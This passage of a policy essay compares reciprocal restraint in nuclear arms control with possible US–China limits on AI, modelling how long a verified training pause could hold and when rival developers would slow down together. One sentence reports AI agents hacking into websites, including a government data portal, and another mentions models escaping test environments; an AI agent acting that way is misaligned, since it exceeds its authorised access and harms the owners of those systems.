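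Three of the six cases led to matching restraint. Six cases are too few to support statistical conclusions, and these are well known partly because historians found them interesting. They do allow a closer look at why governments accepted some offers and not others.

### An offer that suits the one who makes it

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series. In August he offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were to open, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped.

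The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years without a signed agreement, though its terms became steadily vaguer. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not agreed to pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever detonated. It had prepared in secret while its diplomats were still discussing a ban in Geneva. The United States tested underground within two weeks, but it had let its preparations for atmospheric tests lapse and could not resume those until April 1962. Its threat to answer in kind was credible, but it could not do so quickly. Everyone could see the explosions, but nobody outside had seen the preparations, which gave the Soviet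 Union a lead of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

The Haynes–Yoder argument applies here too. Washington could infer little about Soviet intentions from Soviet restraint between 1958 and 1961, because a government planning to resume testing would have behaved the same way until its bombs were ready.

President Kennedy's offer in June 1963 was just as convenient for the side making it, because the United States had finished its series of atmospheric tests the previous November. In a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and announced talks in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. On 2 July the Soviet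 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three nuclear powers in the negotiations signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) treated these months as a real test of ideas like Osgood's, and the sequence looks like GRIT. Kennedy announced a small step, carried it out without waiting and received several small steps in return. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and Western negotiators had already proposed a partial ban in 1962. The speech may therefore have influenced the timing of the ban more than anyone's views.

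The limit was also easier to keep than the 1958 one. Instruments outside a country can detect tests in the atmosphere. The United States feared that it would mistake small underground tests for earthquakes and demanded seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. The treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, and both countries carried out hundreds more of them. They banned the tests they could monitor, which were also the easiest to give up because each country could still develop new warheads underground.

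### A moratorium that nobody joined

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985. He extended it several times and invited the United States to join. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing three weeks after the first American test of 1987.

American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests just before stopping, as it had in 1958. They also doubted that they could detect small explosions. Gorbachev partly addressed this doubt in July 1986 by letting American scientists from a private organization set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

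This did not change the Reagan administration's position, because detection was not its only objection. It said it also wanted to keep testing to develop new weapons and check old ones. For Washington, this may have been a deadlock that no first step by Moscow could have ended.

The Soviet moratorium of 1985 did have some effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviet Union also held back, though it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. After Gorbachev announced a similar one-year halt in October 1991, Congress imposed a nine-month American pause in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had less use for new warheads, so fewer Americans had a reason to oppose a response.

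Goldstein and Freeman interpreted Gorbachev's policy as large-scale GRIT, a strategy of making unilateral concessions to encourage the other side to reciprocate. His concessions came before the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991, but they are weaker evidence about reciprocity than they seem. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending for domestic reasons, which gave him a motive to continue whether or not Washington responded.

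### Withdrawals without inspectors

The quickest exchange of restraint in the table involved no inspections. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its land-based short-range missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for a reply. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced very similar measures and added the halt to testing.

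Bush wanted to move quickly because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet republics were breaking away, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread among them. A treaty would have taken years. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev grounds to bring those weapons back to Russia, and the Soviet and Russian armies had finished moving them by the following spring.

Gorbachev answered Bush's restraint with his own, but the exchange was only partly reciprocal in the sense used here, because neither side's limit depended much on the other's. American generals saw little military use for nuclear shells that could barely reach beyond a reunited Germany, and Bush would probably not have put them back if Gorbachev had done nothing.

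That may also be why the lack of inspectors mattered so little at first. If the other side cheated, the United States would still have given up only weapons it no longer wanted. The lack of inspectors mattered more when American officials later accused Russia of keeping some of the warheads it had promised to eliminate, because the two governments had not agreed on a way to check.

### Freezing an advantage

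In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after complaining for years that Russia's 9M729 missile violated it. Russia denied this. President Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until similar American missiles appeared there, and invited NATO to do the same.

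NATO refused a freeze because it believed that Russia had already deployed several battalions of 9M729 missiles. If so, a freeze would have stopped the United States from catching up. In 2020 Putin proposed that each side inspect the weapons that worried it, including Russia's missiles in Kaliningrad and American launchers in Romania. An inspection of Kaliningrad would have shown NATO what was there, but not what Russia kept elsewhere.

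The United States brought a launcher for medium-range missiles to the Philippines in April 2024, and that July it agreed with Germany to station longer-range missiles there from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

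Each government could present its own conduct as a response to the other's, because Moscow dated the exchange from the American withdrawal and Washington dated it from the Russian missile. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, quoted by Crescenzi and colleagues, described something similar in the détente of the 1970s, which collapsed partly because each superpower thought the other was exploiting its restraint.

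### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges. Inspections stopped during the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would stay within the limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026), Washington did not want to limit its arsenal while China was enlarging its own.

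Accounts of what followed disagree. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In October the newspaper wrote that the two countries were left without even tacit understandings about their arsenals. If there was a handshake deal, it was a poor basis for reciprocity, because neither side had said publicly what would break it.

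After the expiry, both countries could still stay near the old numbers out of caution or because exceeding them is expensive, but each now has to guess more about the other's arsenal. Satellite images show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, and both countries have missiles with room for more. France has also become more secretive. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that President Macron said in March 2026 that France would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal, which it plans to enlarge.

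### Who has to be counted

The United States will accept new nuclear limits only if they include China. China says the United States and Russia should make large cuts first because they have far more warheads. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* gives estimates of just over 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Each would have to scrap almost nine in ten of its warheads to match China. Russia says it cannot ignore the weapons of Britain and France.

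These demands could be impossible to meet together. Suppose the United States insisted on having at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia on at least as many as the United States, Britain and France combined. With a letter for each country's arsenal (U, R, C, B and F), that means

U ≥ R + C

R ≥ U + B + F

Adding the two lines and cancelling U and R leaves 0 ≥ C + B + F, so both demands can be met only if China, Britain and France have no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia has stated its position this bluntly, and a government that feels safe with enough weapons to survive an attack does not need to match anybody. But the closer each comes to wanting as many weapons as all its possible enemies combined, the less room there is for a deal, even if every government is honest and every warhead can be counted.

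In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin held what Kang describes as the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since New START expired. Xi proposed regular high-level meetings and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention negotiations on reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The three also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, pointed out that Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same 41 years earlier. They did so three months into a Soviet test moratorium that the United States never joined, and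 two years before the INF Treaty.

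## Which limits on AI could rival states match, and for how long would they hold?

Nuclear powers matched each other's limits most readily when they could detect a breach from abroad, or when neither side much wanted the weapons it was giving up. Few limits on AI meet either condition. The United States and China have begun to discuss some anyway, and Trump and Xi discussed them again in Shenzhen.

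### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments. Officials planned the Trump administration's first such dialogue for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations that month. On 26 September, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

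The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the Chinese and US accounts of what the two leaders agreed. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the outcome similarly but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

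The public statements don't define what counts as an incident, which could be a stolen model, an AI system that breaks into a foreign network, or a market crash. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But the two governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

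Even so, the channel could be useful. The American developer OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But either government can close a channel during a dispute. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023.

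The Shenzhen meeting added little in writing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the official Chinese account, in which Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That readout did not mention AI chips, and the White House had not released its own by the following day, as CNA noted.

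Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. When President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

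It is also unclear whether the promise on military AI is reciprocal, because neither government has said it would drop the promise if the other broke it. Neither has offered to limit how powerful its AI systems become. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

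### Four tests for a limit

Rivals can match a limit only if each side can detect a breach and respond before the breacher's advantage becomes permanent. A reversible response helps, since the two sides can then return to restraint after a mistake. Both sides should also give up about the same amount, or the side that gives up more will want something in return.

The table applies these tests to five possible limits. The entries are judgements, since nobody has yet tried most of these limits between states.

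| Limit | Can the other side see a breach? | Can it answer in time? | Is the answer reversible? | Are the costs equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | If the incident crosses a border | Usually, since silence gains little | Yes | Roughly |
| Human approval of major military action | Hardly ever | Perhaps not during a war | Partly | No, some armies rely more on speed |
| Declared chip counts | Large hidden stocks, probably | Yes, by ending its own declarations | Yes, but it cannot take back what it disclosed | No, China may have smuggled chips to declare |
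| Cap on the size of training runs | Only with access to data centres | Depends on how far the secret run has gone | No | Depends on where the cap is set |
| Pause in training stronger models | Only with access to data centres | For a limited time | No | No, it preserves the leader's advantage |

Agreements to exchange incident notices are the most likely to hold because hiding an incident seldom gives a government a lasting advantage. If Beijing concealed one, Washington could withhold its next notice and resume sending them later. But notices do not limit what either country builds, and a report that a model escaped from its test environment reveals something about what the model can do.

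A rule on human approval is much harder to check. A drone looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved its attack, and an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds technically complies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and an army with that aim loses more by waiting for human approval.

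The same problem affects nuclear launch decisions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has more reason to automate its response than one that feels secure.

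Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Advanced chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure, because few factories make the chips and thousands running together use a lot of electricity. But a chip count shows only how much a country could train, so it would not reveal what the country is training. Under a limit based on chip counts, China would also have to declare any chips smuggled to it in breach of American export controls, which could help Washington find the smugglers.

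Caps and pauses restrict the training of powerful models directly, but inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work on the same chips. The obvious response to a breach is to resume training. Unlike a tariff, that is hard to undo, because researchers would still know how they built a model after training stopped again.

A pause keeps the follower behind for as long as it lasts. NATO feared that Russia's proposed missile freeze would preserve a Russian lead in the same way. A cap at the leader's current level instead lets the follower catch up, so the leader has more reason to object to a cap than to a pause.

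### How long a mutual pause could last

If one country secretly resumes training during a pause, the other has to find out and restart before it loses its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long that takes for a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done (*diffusion*).

Diffusion makes a halted leader safer than its six-month lead suggests, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In a simple version of the model, let G be the gap in capability, *a* the progress that the follower makes each month by its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (not the discount factor here). The time the follower needs to catch up is then

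T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower's own research adds 3.39 points and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap. The follower starts by gaining about 16.7 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in six months. But because diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, 31 points remain after six months and take another six to close, so T is 12 months. In the full model, research speeds up as AI systems improve, but Gan chose the inputs to give the same starting figure.

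During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every twelve months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore takes less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it |
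|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the breach in time, the other country restarts and both get 1 point for racing.

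Let q be the chance of getting caught in time. Advancing secretly is then worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, and complying is worth 2.5, so deterrence requires

q ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32

If inspectors would detect a breach at an average rate of m findings a month, the probability that they catch it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This probability reaches 0.32 when mw is 0.383, so halving the response window doubles the detection rate m needed to reach it.

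Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 points for every unit of m, the monthly rate of findings. A pause is worth only 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, deterring a breach requires a response window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breach after that date, but the monitoring would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

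| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable response window | Last month, if the other side restarts at once | Last month, if restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | Never workable | Never workable |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin, because the required window is longer than the 12 months available at the start. If it costs half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8. By then, a secret programme could not catch up before the restart that both sides have scheduled for month 36.

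These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much the two countries value survival and control. The group's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the baseline result allows.

The end date depends heavily on the assumptions. If computing power doubles every three months, the pause lasts only until month 10.9. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control at stake in a race, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the pause ends in month 10.8. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the pause becomes less risky and lasts until month 25.5.

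Similar rivals have less time. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, so a pause could not begin at the baseline cost of monitoring. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the side that broke the pause ahead. A pause would then be possible only if a short lead were not decisive. If winning took a 12-month lead, the pause could last until month 12.4.

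American chip controls may therefore lengthen the response window by slowing China's research. In the model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives the leader another month and a half. But China would then have more reason to see a pause as a way of keeping it behind. Bessent has said China is probably many years behind in chips, though he has reason to say so as an official defending the controls.

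The pact can fail if a race is too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The game's baseline gives a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, whereas the scenario it draws on implies 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach, so its threat is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the pact is then workable only until month 10.4. At 28 per cent, the leader would restart, but a pause is worth so little that the countries would stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

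The deterrence is also limited, because with a 32 per cent chance of getting caught in time, a government that broke the pact would succeed about two times in three. By the same formula, keeping its chance of success to one in ten would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Finally, inspectors in this model never report a breach that did not happen. If they had a 1 per cent chance of doing so each month, the chance of at least one false alarm by month 18.9 would be 17 per cent. Westland could let a doubtful cut in lorry permits pass and see what Eastland did the next year, but during an AI pause, waiting for a second report uses up the response window.

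### What inspectors would learn

Gan's monitoring cost covers the resources spent on monitoring, but inspections can also reveal secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to verify a limit can threaten the inspected country's security. If a country values its secrets more than the limit, it will refuse inspection even if it intends to comply.

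This could easily happen with AI. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn where the centre gets its power, what the army uses it for and how its engineers make training more efficient. Leaks about training efficiency would speed up diffusion. If inspections raised the rate of diffusion by 50% in the simple version of the model above, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 9.7, shortening the response window that verification was supposed to protect.

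Suppose the game also included the secrets each country reveals by opening up, as a one-off loss of 0.5 points, a third of the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Each country would then give up at most 1 point for monitoring, so the shortest workable window would rise from 6.89 to 10.3 months and the pause would fail just before month 6. If the loss were more than about 0.64 points, the pause could not begin.

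One way to verify a limit on training runs is to build the check into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that can generate verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. In principle, inspectors could use it to confirm that a chip had taken no part in a training run above an agreed size, without seeing the code, data or model.

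Both countries would have to trust that processor. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied building any in. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security features would be good enough, and note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards.

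They suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use unless the other had it too. Both processors would still need a tamper-proof case, perhaps with one bloc's case inside the other's. The second set of parts might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

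Someone would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a government slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 100 doctored devices it would be only about 10 per cent. That matters more for theft, where one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, than for a secret training run, which needs many chips.

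Such hardware could reduce both the cost of monitoring and the loss of secrets, but only for chips that contain it. Governments would still have to register the powerful chips already in use, and intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden ones. China would also have to put the processor into the chips it makes. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to develop their own.

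### Threatening sabotage

Restarting one's own programme is a slow response to a breach. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance through cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres, and that the expectation of sabotage should deter every leading power from making such a bid. They called this deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

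Unlike a matched pause, the threat of sabotage requires no agreement, and a country that is behind in research can make it too. In Gan's game, the threat could also help a pause last. If sabotage cut the payoff for a country caught breaking the pause from 1 point to 0, a 22 per cent chance of being caught in time would be enough to deter it, and the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 to 4.4 months.

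But the attacker also has to prefer sabotage to restarting its own research, which is doubtful if the victim might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage also gives both sides a reason to hide or bury their data centres, and an attacker could use an inspector's list of sites to choose targets. Sabotage could therefore make the secrecy problem worse while reducing the amount of monitoring needed. A government that bombs a data centre because of a false alarm also cannot undo the damage.

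It is also unclear when a state should attack. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments will judge AI's effect on the balance of power differently, partly because they cannot measure AI capabilities well. One state may think it is enforcing a limit while the other thinks it has been attacked for ordinary research.

Researchers also disagree about how likely such attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who consider preventive war unlikely, at the other. It also cites work concluding that AI is unlikely to give one state a permanent and decisive advantage, because that state would need to be able to limit the harm from a retaliatory attack. If so, states would have less reason to risk a war to stop a rival.

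### Reassurance from the leader

Patell and Guest consider another way to make preventive war less likely. The United States could try to show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Unlike a pause, which limits the power a country acquires, this would limit how the United States uses its power. China would not have to offer anything in return.

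An American president could make a public promise that a successor couldn't break without damaging the country's reputation. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that guide their models' behaviour. The most convincing steps would be what Patell and Guest call *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to overpower a rival later.

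Promises alone are unreliable for two reasons. First, an aggressive government could behave well until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word, because it would gain more than it lost in reputation. Good behavior before that point therefore reveals little about a government's intentions, as with the Soviet pause in nuclear testing before 1961. Second, those intentions may change, through an election or because overwhelming power has come within reach. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

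Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may still be enough. China does not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. If Beijing thinks disaster requires all three, and gives each a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 12.5 per cent. A promise that lowers the chance of use to 30 per cent cuts the risk to 7.5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war.

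Reassurance could also make a matched pause easier to accept. The pause leaves the leader ahead, and the follower will object less if it expects the leader not to exploit that advantage.

### When self-interest would be enough

A country might also pause because racing is too dangerous for itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each pause or race towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. Each state's choice depends mainly on how bad its government thinks that catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

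In a simplified model, winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, assume there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and that the racing state otherwise wins. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.33. A government will therefore match the other's pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 2.33 times as bad as winning would be good.

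If the loser shares in the benefits and gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 0.67. A less hostile rivalry therefore makes a pause easier to sustain.

But in this simple case, if the other state is already racing, a state that pauses gives up its chance of winning and still faces the 15 per cent risk. As in the stag hunt, it therefore races too, however large C is. In the fuller model, if a catastrophe would do enough harm, both states can choose to pause whatever the other does. Their limits would then match without being reciprocal, and neither would need to threaten the other.

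Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader has a good chance of winning without taking risks, while the follower sees the pause as its opportunity to overtake. When the two states are nearly equal and neither fears a catastrophe enough, both race.

The seven researchers argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, and cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Some of that polling comes from the Future of Life Institute, which employs two of the researchers and published a call for a ban. Public fear has not become policy in Washington, where Trump has called the technology "almost completely good".

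China's intentions are also disputed. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Critics of a one-sided American moratorium point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence by investing more than $53 billion.

A pause is most fragile if only one government is frightened, because the other may resume development and count on the frightened one to stay paused. Honest incident notices could help by giving Washington and Beijing some of the same evidence about how AI systems fail. But a government that wanted to keep racing could blame each failure on the other side's poor engineering.

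## When would competing AI developers gain by slowing down together?

AI companies face much the same choice as rival governments. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes coordination so hard.

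The contest between AI developers differs from the game over lorry permits in three ways. A developer can choose any speed, including a complete stop, whereas a government in the permit game can only cut its permits or keep them. A developer that gets ahead may stay ahead permanently. And a bad enough disaster would end the contest for every developer, including any that had slowed down. The risk of such a disaster gives each developer a reason of its own to slow down, but one that does so alone still faces the danger its rivals create.

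### Skimping on safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and several later models build on theirs. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The firm with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

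Suppose two firms have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the loser gets nothing. The weaker firm cuts its safety to 0, which gives it a score of 0.5. The stronger firm can then choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, so the chance of a disaster is about 70 per cent. The winner's lead limits how safe it can be, so if the two firms were equally capable, a disaster would be certain.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses only once, so it cannot use what it learns to reward a rival for holding back.

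### When pacing is worth more than racing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold represents what safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 (here g is not the forgiveness rate).

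A disaster can happen only when the frontier is above the threshold. The yearly rate at which disaster then strikes is called the *hazard*, and it may increase as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A hazard of 0.1 a year means roughly a one in ten chance of disaster each year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

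Suppose both firms are at the threshold and each earns a profit of 1 a year. If they *pace*, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and there is no danger. With a discount rate r, those profits are worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β a year. But a firm collects next year's profit only if no disaster happens first, so a constant hazard λ works like extra discounting:

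R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the denominator of P is no larger than that of R, which gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up each year by pacing, and the left-hand side is the hazard they avoid.

For example, let r be 0.3, α − β be 0.2 and g be 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 years of current profit, and racing is worth the same at the cut-off hazard of 0.1 a year. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.67, so both firms prefer to race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39 per cent. At 0.15, racing is worth only 4, so both prefer to pace.

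These firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would start to prefer pacing at a lower level of hazard.

When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards later in the race, so their effective hazard is higher.

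### Why firms may race anyway

The condition compares two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own speed, so the condition does not yet show that pacing is an equilibrium.

The same cut-off determines whether a promise to pace can hold. A firm that races from a tie sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race, and it earns at least as much because its rival may be slower. It can therefore guarantee itself R whatever the other firm does. If R is larger than P, no promise to pace will hold. If P is at least as large as R, the threat of racing permanently after a breach can keep both firms pacing.

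Racing can be an equilibrium at the same hazard. Suppose a firm at the threshold is 0.2 units ahead of a rival that never slows down. With g at 0.5, it can pace for 0.4 years before the rival catches up. It gives up 0.2 units of capability, which costs 0.2α in profit growth, and avoids 0.4 years of hazard. Pacing is worthwhile only if 0.4λ exceeds 0.2α, or in general if

λ > (1 − g)α

The cut-off depends on α alone because the rival advances at full speed either way, so the slower firm gets no benefit from a slower rival. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the example has these three regions:

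| Effective hazard | Joint pacing an equilibrium? | Permanent racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.2 | Yes | No |

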